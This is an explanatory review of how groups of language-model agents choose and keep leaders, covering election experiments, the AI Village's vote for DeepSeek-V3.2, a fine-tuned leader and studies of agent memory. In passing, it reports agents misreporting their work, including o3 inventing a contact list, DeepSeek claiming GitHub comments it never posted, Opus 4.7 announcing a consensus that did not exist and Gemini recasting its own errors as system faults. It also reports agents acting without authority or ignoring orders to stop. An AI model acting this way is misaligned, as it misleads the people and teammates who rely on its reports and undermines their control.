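When identities were visible, the elected leader scored on average 14.5% lower than the best member. Self-exclusion accounted for 5.0 points of this gap and peer-exclusion for 9.5. Groups elected a man 57 times out of 88, although men and women did about equally well on the task. Men rated their willingness to lead at 6.7 on average, compared with 5.5 for women.

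With animal names, the gap shrank to 10.7%. Peer-exclusion fell by more than half, to 4.2 points, while self-exclusion stayed about the same, at 6.5. Men still put themselves forward more, but they won only 54 of the 99 elections. Some of the voters' mistakes evidently came from the names and avatars.

A randomly chosen leader would also tend to score below the group's best member, so these figures need to be compared with that gap. People averaged about 3.2 out of 5, and their scores typically varied by about a point. The best of four such people should therefore score about one point more than a randomly chosen member, a gap of 20% of the maximum score or about 24% of the best member's score. The elections did better than random choice, but they achieved only about a quarter to a half of the improvement that always choosing the best member would have brought.

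No voter could have chosen perfectly, because five questions are too few to tell able members from lucky ones. If every member had the same 64% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would spread the scores by about a point, which matches the observed spread.

### Models voting on human conversations

Qian and colleagues then simulated each group with language-model agents. Each agent received one person's age, sex, ethnicity and survey answers and was told to respond as that person would. It read the transcript of the real chat, rated its willingness to lead, voted and did the task. The main models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, the small models Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offered in April 2025. The researchers later added Google's open model Gemma 3. All four are far behind current models.

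The agents judged human discussions and never talked among themselves. The researchers had tried letting models write the discussions, but those conversations went in directions the human ones had not. The results can therefore show how a model picks a leader after reading a conversation, but not whether an agent can become leader by talking.

The table gives each total gap, with self-exclusion and then peer-exclusion in brackets. Some parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

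| Voters | Identities visible | Animal names | No personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.5% (5.0 + 9.5) | 10.7% (6.5 + 4.2) | not possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% (4.3 + 6.4) | 9.3% (5.1 + 4.2) | 11.3% (2.6 + 8.7) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.5% (2.3 + 10.2) | 11.1% (1.6 + 9.5) | 12.9% (4.0 + 8.9) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.0% (1.8 + 6.1) | 9.5% (3.4 + 6.1) | 10.3% (2.0 + 8.3) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2.0% (0.7 + 1.4) | 4.2% (2.6 + 1.6) | 6.1% (2.2 + 3.8) |

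Gemini reproduced the human pattern. Its gap was somewhat smaller, but neither the total gap nor either of its parts differed significantly from the human figures. When identities were visible, Gemini's groups elected the same person as the human group 45.5% of the time, compared with 46.6% for GPT-4.1 mini, 28.4% for Claude and 25% expected by chance.

In the last column, the agents read the chats from the groups with animal names but learned nothing about the people they were playing. Agreement with the human choice dropped to 33.3% for Gemini, 29.3% for GPT-4.1 mini and 22.2% for Claude, none of them clearly better than chance. The agents could still see who had written most and who had sounded sure, so that information alone did not lead them to the human choice. The low agreement may be partly due to which candidates stood. Without personal details, the agents rated their willingness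 almost identically, so the ratings were little help in deciding who should stand.

### Why Claude's 2% is less impressive than it looks

Qian and colleagues read Claude's tiny gap as a sign that it chose leaders on merit, and suggest that seeing people's identities prompted it to correct for bias. The gap may instead be small because Claude's agents had such similar scores. They averaged about 2.8 out of 5 and hardly varied, and in 82 of the 88 groups at least one man and one woman tied for the top score. When most members of a group are equally good, the choice of leader makes little difference, and picking leaders at random from these agents would also have left a gap of only a few per cent.

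Another weakness of the comparison is that the gap for a model's group is calculated from the agents' scores, while the chat shows the reasoning of the people they were imitating. An agent that voted for the most sensible person in the chat might still get a leader who scored badly, because the score came from the agent imitating that person.

The researchers measured competence and recognition but did not count messages or hedged statements, and they leave analysis of the transcripts to future work. One ballot they printed suggests that this analysis would be worth doing. The agent playing Steve ranked Jon first, Serena second and Rose third, explaining that Jon seemed "the most decisive and confident" and that Rose seemed less certain. Jon had written 15 messages in the chat, Serena 11 and Rose 5, so Steve's ranking matched the order of their message counts.

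Rose had only stated her choices, in a word or two each. Three of her five were correct by the standard answer key for Lost at Sea, which ranks a mirror and a can of oil highest because they can be used to signal to rescuers. Jon got two right, and so did Serena before Jon talked her out of one of them. This is a single chat, and Rose beat Jon by only one question. The instructions also invited such a vote by suggesting a high rank for anyone who stood out as "more capable or persuasive". Still, the result looks a lot like Anderson and Kilduff's experiments, in which students took confidence for competence.

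### Electing a leader to protect a shared lake

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, held elections among agents that were affected by the result. In the main version, eight agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's limit. A run lasts six months unless the fish nearly run out first.

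The fish stock doubles in an average month, so a full lake can lose 50 tons and recover. That allows each agent 6.25 tons. An agent that takes more earns more immediately but reduces everyone's later catches.

Four of the agents are candidates, with different instructions about whose gains matter. An altruistic agent is told to sacrifice its own catch for the others, and a prosocial one to help everybody do well, itself included. An individualistic agent is told to consider only its own catch, and a competitive one to try to beat the rest as well. Every month, each candidate writes an agenda with its principles, quotas and plans for enforcement. The other four agents read the agendas in random order and vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

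The winner's agenda then guides the group. Only the winner sees what each agent caught, and it reports the figures to the others, truthfully or not. It cannot enforce a quota, because everyone still fishes in private.

Altruistic and prosocial candidates won most often. In the line-up with one candidate of each kind, they together took between three and four votes a month, and the competitive candidate often got none. Exceptions occurred mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where individualistic candidates were sometimes in contention, particularly when the instructions allowed agents to deceive one another.

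Voters could easily tell the candidates' values apart. In the printed examples, the individualist wrote in its agenda that its main goal was to catch as much as possible for itself, and a competitive candidate allowed to deceive also wrote that it would put its own income first. The agents voted based on these declared values, not on competence or amount of talk. All the agents in a run used the same model, so no candidate was more able than another, and every agenda followed the same format.

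In the printed election, Julia, the altruist, and Kate, the prosocial candidate, both promised fair quotas, so voters could not distinguish them by their declared values. Three of the four voters chose Julia, and all three praised her plan as more detailed or more structured. That may be a small advantage for saying more, but Faulkner and colleagues did not measure the length of the agendas.

### The losers kept their voice

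To see who had influence in the monthly discussions, the researchers counted how often agents mentioned one another by name or nominated one another to speak next. Prosocial candidates averaged 82.6 such references and competitive ones 63.4, a difference that could be due to chance. In line-ups that leaned towards selfish candidates, the individualists scored highest on a measure that gives more weight to references from well-connected agents, but they seldom won. The researchers call this the "Losing Voice" effect.

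A mention is a weak sign of influence because agents also name each other to complain, as Kate did when she pointed out that Jack and Noah had caught 75 tons between them. One printed discussion gives better evidence. Julia, the elected leader, proposed a quota of 4.1 tons each. Jack, an individualist who had caught 20 tons the month before, replied first and asked for 6. Emma, Luke, Noah and Olivia then backed his figure, largely in his words. Julia raised her proposal to 5 tons and then to 5.5, which Luke accepted for the group.

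Jack lost the election but moved the leader about three-quarters of the way to his number. He had influence, as defined at the start, without being the leader. His case combines the first speaker's advantage that Xu and colleagues measured with the habit of compromise that Pappu and colleagues described.

### Elected leaders, fixed leaders and none

Across all 640 runs, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups with no leader and survived 128.6% longer. Compared with groups under one fixed leader, they caught 16.7% more and survived about 35% longer. The results for GPT-4o agents with instructions to be honest show where these averages come from:

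| Leadership | Total catch (tons) | Months survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, average of the four attitudes | 167 | 3.8 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

A fixed competitive leader usually emptied the lake in the first month, which lowered the average for fixed leaders. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader caught more than groups that elected their leader in seven of the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty that Faulkner and colleagues tested, though sometimes by a trivial margin. Elections helped mostly by protecting groups from a bad leader. A developer who already knew which agent was prosocial would usually have done at least as well by appointing it.

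The advantage over groups with no leader is harder to interpret because leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, while the groups that held elections included candidates instructed to care about others. In the GPT-4o runs above, altruistic and prosocial candidates caught well under 6.25 tons a month. Some of the gain probably came from their restraint, which they would have shown even without a vote. Leaderless groups of Gemini agents under honest instructions lasted 5.9 months, slightly longer than the groups with elections, although they caught only about half as much fish.

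### Votes during shared work

In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024) had teams of three GPT-4 agents do housework in a simulated home, such as finding the items for afternoon tea. They told one set of teams to elect a new leader every ten steps and follow its orders.

The agents nominated others for leader about five times as often as themselves, and they soon agreed on one. Occasionally they gave a sign of competence as the reason, such as a teammate having just found a needed item. More often the researchers could not tell whether a vote had a reason at all. One agent nominated a teammate for being the first to propose a search strategy, but the teammate had proposed nothing.

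These teams finished in 49.2 steps on average, compared with 54.7 under a fixed leader and 57.8 with no leader. They also exchanged about 135 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per step, compared with 55 under a fixed leader. Teams that could correct their fixed leader took 50.7 steps and exchanged about 63 tokens per step, so they got most of the benefit with less than half the communication. Because the votes were so arbitrary, the gain from elections may come more from the extra communication than from better leaders.

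Agents can also vote based on factors unrelated to the job. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 agents from several open models to agree on a leader. Each agent voted every round and wrote to two others, and the group succeeded once at least three-quarters of the votes went to one candidate. No candidate was better than another, and no agent gained from who won.

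When the agents could see each other's model family, they agreed more with members of their own family and split into camps, and elections took about 1.4 times as many rounds. The camps followed the labels even when Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled them so they no longer matched the real models. Camps also formed around colours, but disappeared without labels. Since no candidate was more competent than the others, these votes can't show whether a label would outweigh a real difference in ability, but labelling agents with their models' names gives a mixed group another reason to choose a poor leader.

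### What a vote adds

When agent_2 took over the search for the pollution source, its teammates' submissions showed that they obeyed it, but nobody asked them whether they wanted it in charge. A vote records that preference and counts quiet and talkative members equally. It also produces a definite choice of leader that can be compared with the group's best member, which makes it possible to measure the optimal leader gap.

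An election can produce a leader whom nobody would have followed unprompted, and the experiment's rules determine what that leader can do. The winner in Qian and colleagues' groups answered five questions alone and directed no one. In Faulkner and colleagues' simulation, the winner set a quota that the others could ignore. Only Guo and colleagues told their agents to obey. The rules also determine who can win. An able agent that does not put itself forward might win an open ballot, but it could not stand under the rule that limits candidates to the two most willing members.

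These voters had worked with the candidates for at most a short simulated task. By contrast, the agents of the AI Village had months of shared history, recorded in memory notes, when they held a live election in January 2026.

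## The leader elected by the AI Village agents in January 2026

The agents in the AI Village run on models from several companies, share a group chat and work towards a common goal. AI Digest, a British non-profit, has run the project every weekday since April 2025. The agents elected a leader on January 5, 2026, but the election was not an experiment. No researcher tested the agents individually beforehand, and there was no comparison group without a leader.

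### How the Village works

Each agent has its own computer, with internet access and an email account. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (2026), an agent's prompt contains a description of its situation, its memory notes, the latest chat messages and its own recent actions. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to add to its notes and then resets its context. Staff usually post a new goal each Monday and rarely step in after that.

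Around the time of the election, 11 agents worked together for four hours a day, according to Tekofsky in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the project's own review. Five were Claude models, three were versions of GPT-5 and two were Gemini models. The other was DeepSeek-V3.2, which had joined late in 2025. It can't process images, so it works only by typing commands and sometimes has to ask other agents to do tasks that need a mouse and screen.

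### The vote

The main record of the election is AI Digest's day-by-day account, *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the account, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.

On the project's 279th day, staff told the agents to elect a leader, who would choose the goal for the week. Several Claude and Gemini agents proposed rules and platforms. GPT-5 drew up a timetable with a Google Form as the ballot, but nobody published the form. The agents waited past the 10:35 deadline and at 11:25 decided to vote in the chat instead.

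The agents used approval voting, in which each voter can back as many candidates as it likes. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. If all 11 agents voted, at least five backed all three. The vote mainly showed that the agents were happy to approve of one another. They then had to choose one candidate in a quick runoff, which DeepSeek won with seven votes, while the other two received one and none.

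AI Digest's account gives the vote totals but not the voters' reasons. Loyalty to a model family, which split the groups in Del Giudice and colleagues' elections, doesn't explain the result. Almost half the agents were Claude models, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got at most one vote in the runoff. The seven votes for DeepSeek may not have been independent, since later voters could see how others had voted if the runoff also took place in the chat.

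DeepSeek decided that the Village would build an interactive fiction game. The next morning, the agents' screens still showed the instruction to elect a leader, which caused some confusion. GPT-5.1 ruled that DeepSeek's term lasted a week rather than a day, so they didn't vote again until Friday, Day 283, when DeepSeek won a second election 9 to 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was running against DeepSeek, also voted for it.

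### Who did the work

The staff's instructions gave the leader one clear power, which was to choose the goal. Other agents did much of the work on the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet packed it into an archive but left the archive private, so nobody else could open it. Once the others had access, the team found syntax errors, duplicated scenes and broken links. Fixing the game took four rounds because each of the first three left a new problem, such as endings that no longer worked.

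Claude Opus 4.5 saw each fix through testing and wrote six scenes from scratch because they were missing from the backups. Gemini 3 Pro built the test suites. DeepSeek declared the game finished about half an hour before the deadline.

After its re-election, DeepSeek chose a knowledge base about the Village as the next goal, and the agents put together 40 entries that day. Each agent's machine is closed off from the rest, so the others couldn't download the finished archive from DeepSeek's computer. The team had released the game through a public Google Drive link, but DeepSeek couldn't use Drive's graphical interface, so it converted the archive to text and began posting it to the chat in 12 pieces. The chat cut off the first piece, and the day ended with the archive still on DeepSeek's machine.

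This was a limit on DeepSeek's tools rather than evidence of poor judgment. But other evidence suggests that the agents passed over a stronger candidate. Tekofsky reports that Opus 4.5 worked at nearly double the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing 15 chess matches to Sonnet's 8 in one tournament and making 18 exhibits to Sonnet's 8 for an online museum. Claude models also led on nearly every goal of 2025. DeepSeek won the chess tournament, but it used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player.

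These counts come from work that agents did largely on their own, so they are closer to a measure of competence than anything from the election week. But they don't include a score for every candidate on the same task, so the optimal leader gap can't be calculated.

The account of the debugging is weak evidence too. According to the notes to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the models that wrote the project's summaries couldn't see inside the agents' computer sessions. So an agent that announced its fixes in the chat would get more credit than one that made them quietly. Opus 4.5 posted more messages per hour than any of the other ten agents, so its reputation as the week's best debugger may partly reflect how much it talked. The model that wrote the summary was also a Claude model, like Opus 4.5.

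### How much the candidates talked

AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a profile of one of the voters, gives message rates for all the agents. The rates seem to cover that voter's time in the Village, from November 2025 to March 2026.

| Agent | Messages per hour | Part in the election |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.8 | not among the three in the runoff |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.4 | lost the runoff |
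| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.0 | lost the runoff |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.3 | won |
| GPT-5 | 2.2 | organised the ballot that never appeared |

DeepSeek ranked eighth of the 11 agents in message rate and was the quietest of the three finalists. The babble hypothesis predicts the opposite, but this is weak evidence against it, since the quietest of three candidates would win one time in three by chance. The rates also include two months after the election, and they count messages rather than words. Agents also don't fully control how often they post. In an earlier analysis, *The AI Village in Numbers* (2025), Tekofsky found that differences in chattiness came mostly from the speed of the companies' servers and from the project's software.

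During the election week, Gemini 2.5 Pro began posting about every 45 seconds that it was waiting. This came to 80 messages an hour, roughly five times its average. It called the habit a "critical anti-pattern" and tried to stop by using the pause function. The messages didn't obviously hurt it in the first round, where it got as many approvals as DeepSeek, but the account doesn't date them, so they could have come after the vote.

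The published dataset could settle some of this. It contains about 123,000 chat messages with speakers and times, so a researcher could count each candidate's posts before the vote and look for the reasons voters gave. Without that analysis, it is unclear whether talk or competence mattered more. This is also a single election, and Tekofsky warns that the Village shows only that a behaviour can happen. Each model has one copy there with one set of memories, and another run might have gone differently.

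### Agents that took charge without a vote

Agents in the Village usually get a leader without an election. They set up a rotating leadership during a free week in June 2025, according to AI Digest, and in May 2026 they trained a model to lead them, as AI Village describes in *AIs finetune their own leader*. More often, an agent starts giving others tasks. AI Digest publishes a score for these emergent leaders, which is positive when an agent directs others more often than they direct it.

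In mid-2025, the agents with the highest scores were two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, though o4-mini was there for only two hours. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* shows that o3 posted 16.1 messages an hour, sixth among the nine agents. GPT-4.1 posted the most, at 49.8 an hour, but other agents directed it slightly more than it directed them. Claude Opus 4 was one of the most productive agents and had won a contest to run an online shop, with a profit of $126 against about $40 for its rivals. But other agents gave it 40 tasks, and it gave them four.

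o3 directed the other agents most, though it was neither the most talkative nor the best at the work. It may have been the most convincing. Tekofsky notes that o3 is known for being persuasive, and it won the Village's debating contest. It also once invented a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents believed the list was real for more than eight hours of work.

The message rates and directing scores on AI Digest's pages are enough for a rough test of the babble hypothesis across the whole group:

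| Period | Highest directing score | Most messages per hour | Correlation between the two measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025, 9 agents | o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | about 0.14 |
| November 2025 to March 2026, 16 agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro and o3 | a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 | about 0.09 |
| Later, 16 agents in one chat room | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 0.52 |

The apparent support for the hypothesis in the last row, from AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, depends on one agent. DeepSeek posted 16.8 messages an hour in that room, almost twice as many as the next agent, and had by far the highest directing score. Among the other 15 agents, the correlation is about −0.08. As with agent_2 on the pollution task, the figures also don't show whether the talking or the directing came first.

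Willingness to give orders seems to matter more than competence or talking most, because agents in the Village usually do what a teammate asks. They followed through on 91% of 306 requests from Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a much poorer record, but they still followed through on 86% of its 155 requests, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The difference is small enough to be chance.

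Gemini 2.5 Pro did take charge once, during a project in October 2025 to reduce global poverty. Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that it appointed itself coordinator and sent messages such as "Your goal is countermanded". They also found that it blamed the other models' logic and abilities rather than examining its own contributions. But its own abilities were limited. Earlier that year, it had spent most of two weeks failing to list a single product in its shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place.

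Kozobarich and Horwitz, volunteers who watch the Village closely and don't claim to be rigorous, describe one way confidence beats competence there. Both Gemini models used technical-sounding language to report their own mistakes as faults in the system, and the usually reliable Claude agents came to believe them. Some stopped attempting tasks they were able to do.

Clear evidence doesn't always protect a group from this. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a later game with secret saboteurs, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but several agents still came to doubt the confession, and Opus 4.5, which had spotted it, apologised for spreading unverified information.

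DeepSeek has also put itself in charge without a vote. According to Shaastra's magazine report *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), it appointed itself taskmaster while the agents were testing a video game and demanded status updates every 30 seconds from a struggling GPT agent. DeepSeek's own reports are not always reliable. According to AI Digest's profile of the agent, *DeepSeek News Wire*, it once reported having posted seven technical comments on GitHub, but another agent checked and found none. The profile also credits it with useful work on small tasks that others could check.

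In November 2026, a far more capable agent, GPT-6 Astra, was giving the orders during a project to count the world's AI agents. It told Gemini 2.5 Pro several times to stop approving changes without authority. Gemini promised to stop each time and then did it again. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 asked DeepSeek to stop posting status updates, it posted eight more after the second request. It's unclear whether anyone had put GPT-6 Astra in charge, and these accounts are summaries written by a model. Gemini and DeepSeek usually accepted new tasks from teammates, but the accounts suggest that orders to stop doing something had little effect on them, even from a much stronger model.

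## Whether a leader's position survives days and memory loss

In January, DeepSeek won an election to lead the AI Village for a week, and agent_2 directed its forum team for about five hours. In a group that works together for longer, the leader's position has to last through many context resets.

### Where a position can be stored

After a context reset, an agent reads its own notes, the recent messages in the shared channel and whatever the operator has put in its prompt. Any of these can preserve a leader's position, and so can its followers' notes.

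The leader's notes can hold its plan, the jobs it has handed out and the fact that it is in charge. Without these notes, it may wait for orders instead of giving them, or assign work that someone has already finished. The other agents still remember it as leader, though, and can remind it.

Followers' notes matter because a leader depends on other agents doing as they are told. Two Village agents kept such notes during the project to count the world's AI agents. The saved memory on AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* page, dated 20 November 2026, contains the entry "Lead: Fable 5.2", and that agent was to spend its last session of the week standing by for Fable 5.2's assignment on Monday. Four days later, according to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, another follower noted that it should wait silently for the lead to open the next day and that nobody should repair anything before the lead had ruled. AI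 Digest does not report who put the lead in charge, so the notes may record an appointment rather than leadership that emerged. If the followers lost these notes, they would see the lead's next order as a request from an ordinary teammate. That might change little in the Village, where agents do most of what any teammate asks.

Notes can also preserve an agent's reputation. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 play repeated games of Avalon, in which some players are secretly on the evil side. After each game, the agents write notes on what they observed about every other player, and they receive these notes in later games. They learn everyone's role when a game ends, so an agent's reputation reflects which side it was on as well as how it behaved.

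The shared record is the team's stored chat, forum or code. An agent can check its notes against it, and a newcomer has little other information. If the record disappears, agents that were present may still remember who leads, but agents that join later would have to ask.

The safest place to store a leader's role is in the operator's standing instructions, because the software includes them in the model's input at every turn. *Mesh Memory Protocol* (2026) describes two agents that restarted with fresh context windows in the middle of a job. They got their roles from the session's configuration and their knowledge of the work from their own saved memory. When the software in *Relic* (2026) replaces a team member, it wipes that member's private memory and commitments but recreates the role, and the team's shared work can carry over. A leading role stored this way can outlast any particular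 agent, but it belongs to the operator, who can end it by deleting a line of the instructions.

### How the Village's agents remember

The Village uses all of these. Binksmith explains that when an agent's notes grow too long, the software prompts the agent to shorten them and rejects a rewrite that is far too short. The agent could easily drop a fact such as who is leading when it shortens its notes. Agents do forget useful things, and one might forget that it has a Twitter account and never post there again.

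An agent that realises it has forgotten something can search the Village's history by asking a question about a range of dates. Another model then reads the full chat transcript for those days and writes an answer. Every agent's prompt also contains a reminder of the current goal.

Agents have little reason to doubt their own notes. Kozobarich quotes DeepSeek-V3.2: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." An agent that recorded the wrong leader would probably go on believing the note for as long as it remained.

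But an agent can believe a note and still fail to act on it. On 25 May 2026, the staff asked the agents to spend a day improving their memories. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed an earlier project in which it had sent a teammate the same feedback twice, although its notes contained a rule that should have prevented this. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), it concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 agreed and wrote a program to block duplicate messages. A follower's note about who is in charge has the same weakness, because the follower still has to apply it each time an order arrives.

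### The leader the agents trained

The day after the memory exercise, the staff asked four agents (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6) to make their own leader by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a set of examples.

Two early proposals settled most of the design. GPT-5.5 was the first to describe the leader's character, as a manager that would assign the team's work rather than offer its own ideas. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested a small model with about 8 billion parameters, and had drafted ten training scenarios before the others finished reading about the task. When Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed a model with 35 billion, Opus ignored the suggestion. According to AI Village, Opus assumed that GPT-5.5 agreed with the small model, told Kimi that the group had nearly reached consensus, and got Kimi's consent.

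This looks like the first-speaker advantage that Xu and colleagues measured, except that Opus also reported an agreement that did not yet exist. Gemini had wanted a bigger model for better performance, and performance turned out to be the problem. It's unknown whether the model Gemini suggested would have been big enough.

The staff withdrew the first version of the fine-tuned leader after it stayed silent in the Village for eight minutes. A later version typed its commands into the chat as ordinary text. According to AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader*, it then sent the same request for help eight times in three minutes. The agents had trained it on only a few dozen examples of coordination, and never on the long prompts and tool instructions that a Village agent has to handle.

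The choice of a small model lasted about two days, through at least ten versions and many context resets. By then the agents' training data, code and notes were all based on that choice, so it no longer depended on anyone remembering the argument. On the third day, the staff told the agents to stop training small models and to use Kimi K2.6, the most capable model they could fine-tune.

The agents made the new training examples by instructing the Kimi in their group to act as an ideal leader and saving its answers, which gave 22 different examples. In its own account, AI Village doubts that so few could teach a new ability, but they may have been enough to teach a style of giving orders.

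Even then the new leader seemed to have a fault, because it filled its messages with placeholders. Claude Opus 4.8, which had joined that day, found that the test prompt didn't state the model's current goal. AI Digest reports that adding one line with the goal raised the model's score on the team's test from 0.793 to 0.927. When the staff first ran the Kimi-based leader in the Village, they accidentally gave it the other chat room's goal. It reported that goal and declined to adopt the one its four teammates described, writing that it could only report what its prompt contained.

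### Five days of following orders

On Monday 1 June, a permanent version of the leader replaced the temporary one, and the staff gave the group a new goal, "Follow your leader!" The permanent leader had new accounts and no experience of its own, so it started by reading its predecessor's notes. Within minutes it had announced a dashboard of statistics about the Village and given every teammate a part to write. Seventeen minutes after the announcement, it reported a working version.

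The leader in AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* directed the other agents for 20 hours over five days. It kept its position through about 36 context resets, an estimate based on the 1,456 computer actions reported and one reset for every 40 actions. Its saved memory began by stating that it was the permanent leader of its chat room, and also recorded that nobody had called a vote to replace it.

| Agent | Net orders given per hour | Messages per hour |
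|---|---|---|
| Fine-Tuned Leader | +3.7 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.6 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.7 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.8 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.1 | 3.0 |

The leader posted less than every follower except Kimi, so it did not hold its position by talking most. The others followed through on 99% of its 111 requests, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the earlier figures. The leader followed through on only about a third of the 12 requests they made of it.

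Ability is an unlikely explanation too, although nobody tested the agents individually. The leader and the ordinary Kimi were versions of the same model, yet the leader gave the most orders in the group and the ordinary Kimi received the most. The difference was that the leader had been trained on 22 examples and given a title. The training probably explains why the leader gave so many orders, and the title probably explains why the others obeyed them, but the project never tested one without the other.

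The followers could have voted the leader out at any time. AI Village suggests that they never did because they tend towards consensus, and because the leader kept telling them not to pause, which left them no time to consider how well it was leading. A simpler explanation is that calling a vote would have worked against each agent's own goal, because the goal reminder in its prompt told it at every turn to follow the leader. Even if every agent had lost its notes overnight, each would have read the same instruction the next morning and looked for the leader in the chat.

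A standing instruction was enough to keep a group of capable agents under one leader for the five days, so the result can't show that memory kept the leader in place or that the others had judged it worth following.

Two interruptions hint at how the team worked without its leader. On the Wednesday the staff took the leader offline to fix a bug, and on the Friday it ran out of credits for about an hour. AI Digest describes the second gap as a kind of limbo, which the team filled with reviews and more testing. The leader's own notes give a more favorable account, in which the team merged changes 51 to 58 into the shared code during that hour. The team merged about 60 changes in 20 hours that week, or three an hour, so output did not fall during the gap. But the team seems to have stopped choosing new work. Neither account describes a teammate taking charge, and when the leader came back it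 issued four more rounds of assignments, which the others completed.

Gemini 3.5 Flash depended on the leader most visibly. On nearly every day of the project, it finished a task and then spent several turns searching the Village's history for its next order, although the leader's favourite slogan included a ban on searching. It stopped only when an automated message told it to get on with something. The leader's authority over this agent depended on the shared record, and the agent did nothing when it found no order there.

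The leader left the Village on 8 June, before anyone could learn whether the others would keep following it under a different goal.

### Memory swaps and replaced members

No experiment has let a leader emerge, wiped the group's memory and then checked who led. A few have changed what agents remember about one another, and each covers part of the question.

Memory of who was useful changes whom agents consult. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) had six agents answer questions that depended on two passages of text. Two agents always held the useful passages and four held irrelevant ones, and none knew which was which. In each of three rounds, every agent read one agent's previous answer and revised its own. A separate program chose whose answer each agent read, and learned from whether the revised answer was right.

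After 40 questions, the researchers kept the program's record, erased it, or shuffled it so that most entries belonged to the wrong agent. Over the next 40 questions, groups that kept the record consulted other agents with useful passages more often than groups whose record was erased, by 4.9 percentage points with one model and 4.1 with another. Agents choosing at random would have consulted such peers about 28% of the time. With the first model, a shuffled record was no better than an erased one at steering agents towards useful peers.

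Agents can also rebuild an erased record. With the second model, the advantage of keeping the record fell from 9.6 points in the first half of the new questions to 2.2 in the second (counting an agent's choice of itself), as the agents whose records had been erased learned the same lesson again. With the first model, the advantage stayed at about 4 to 5 points throughout.

None of this clearly improved the answers, as the final scores differed by −1.3 and +0.2 points, both within chance. Chu and colleagues also tried moving the useful passages to other agents, which made the old record wrong. Keeping that record was worth about 1.4 points less than when the passages stayed put, but this difference could also be chance. Their memory consisted of statistics kept by a program rather than notes that agents wrote and read, and being consulted is closer to influence than to leadership.

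Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, put 50 agents on three simulated social platforms and gave them no goal. Each agent had a written character description and its own memory. The researchers ran the same world ten times, then swapped either the descriptions or the accumulated memories between 20 pairs of agents. Either swap moved an agent's behaviour about 60% of the way towards that of the agent whose text it received, and the memory swap moved it slightly further than the description swap. When the researchers restarted an agent in a running world with another agent's description and memories, it behaved like the other agent from its next turn.

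Applied to leadership, this suggests that an agent given the leader's notes would start acting like the leader. The other agents might not obey it, because they know one another by name, and their own notes and the old messages would still point to the original leader.

Alisch and colleagues also found that some of the same pairs of agents became regular contacts in several of the ten worlds, more often than chance or their general sociability would explain. So part of a social position can come from what the agents are like at the start, and that part might re-form after a complete memory wipe. However, the result passed the stricter of their two checks only in the main experiment, not with other models or sets of characters.

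*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replacing a member of an established team. Two agents had to treat a fictional alien under a tight limit on how many characters they could send. The observer could see the symptoms and act on them, while the specialist knew the treatments and told the observer what to do. Over 14 rounds the pair developed a private code, in which "T1 lf gnt 12s" meant a gentle tone lasting 12 seconds.

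The researchers then replaced the observer with a newcomer and showed it the last 0, 1, 5 or 10 rounds of messages and actions. The newcomer never saw the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Over the next 11 rounds, newcomers who had seen more history succeeded more often, and those who had seen less asked the specialist more often to explain parts of the code.

The results varied greatly between pairs. One GPT-5.4 pair succeeded in 84.8% of rounds with its original members and 97.0% with a newcomer, while the rates for an Opus 4.7 pair were 93.9% and 54.5%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose these pairs as examples of codes that passed on well and badly, so they don't show the average result.

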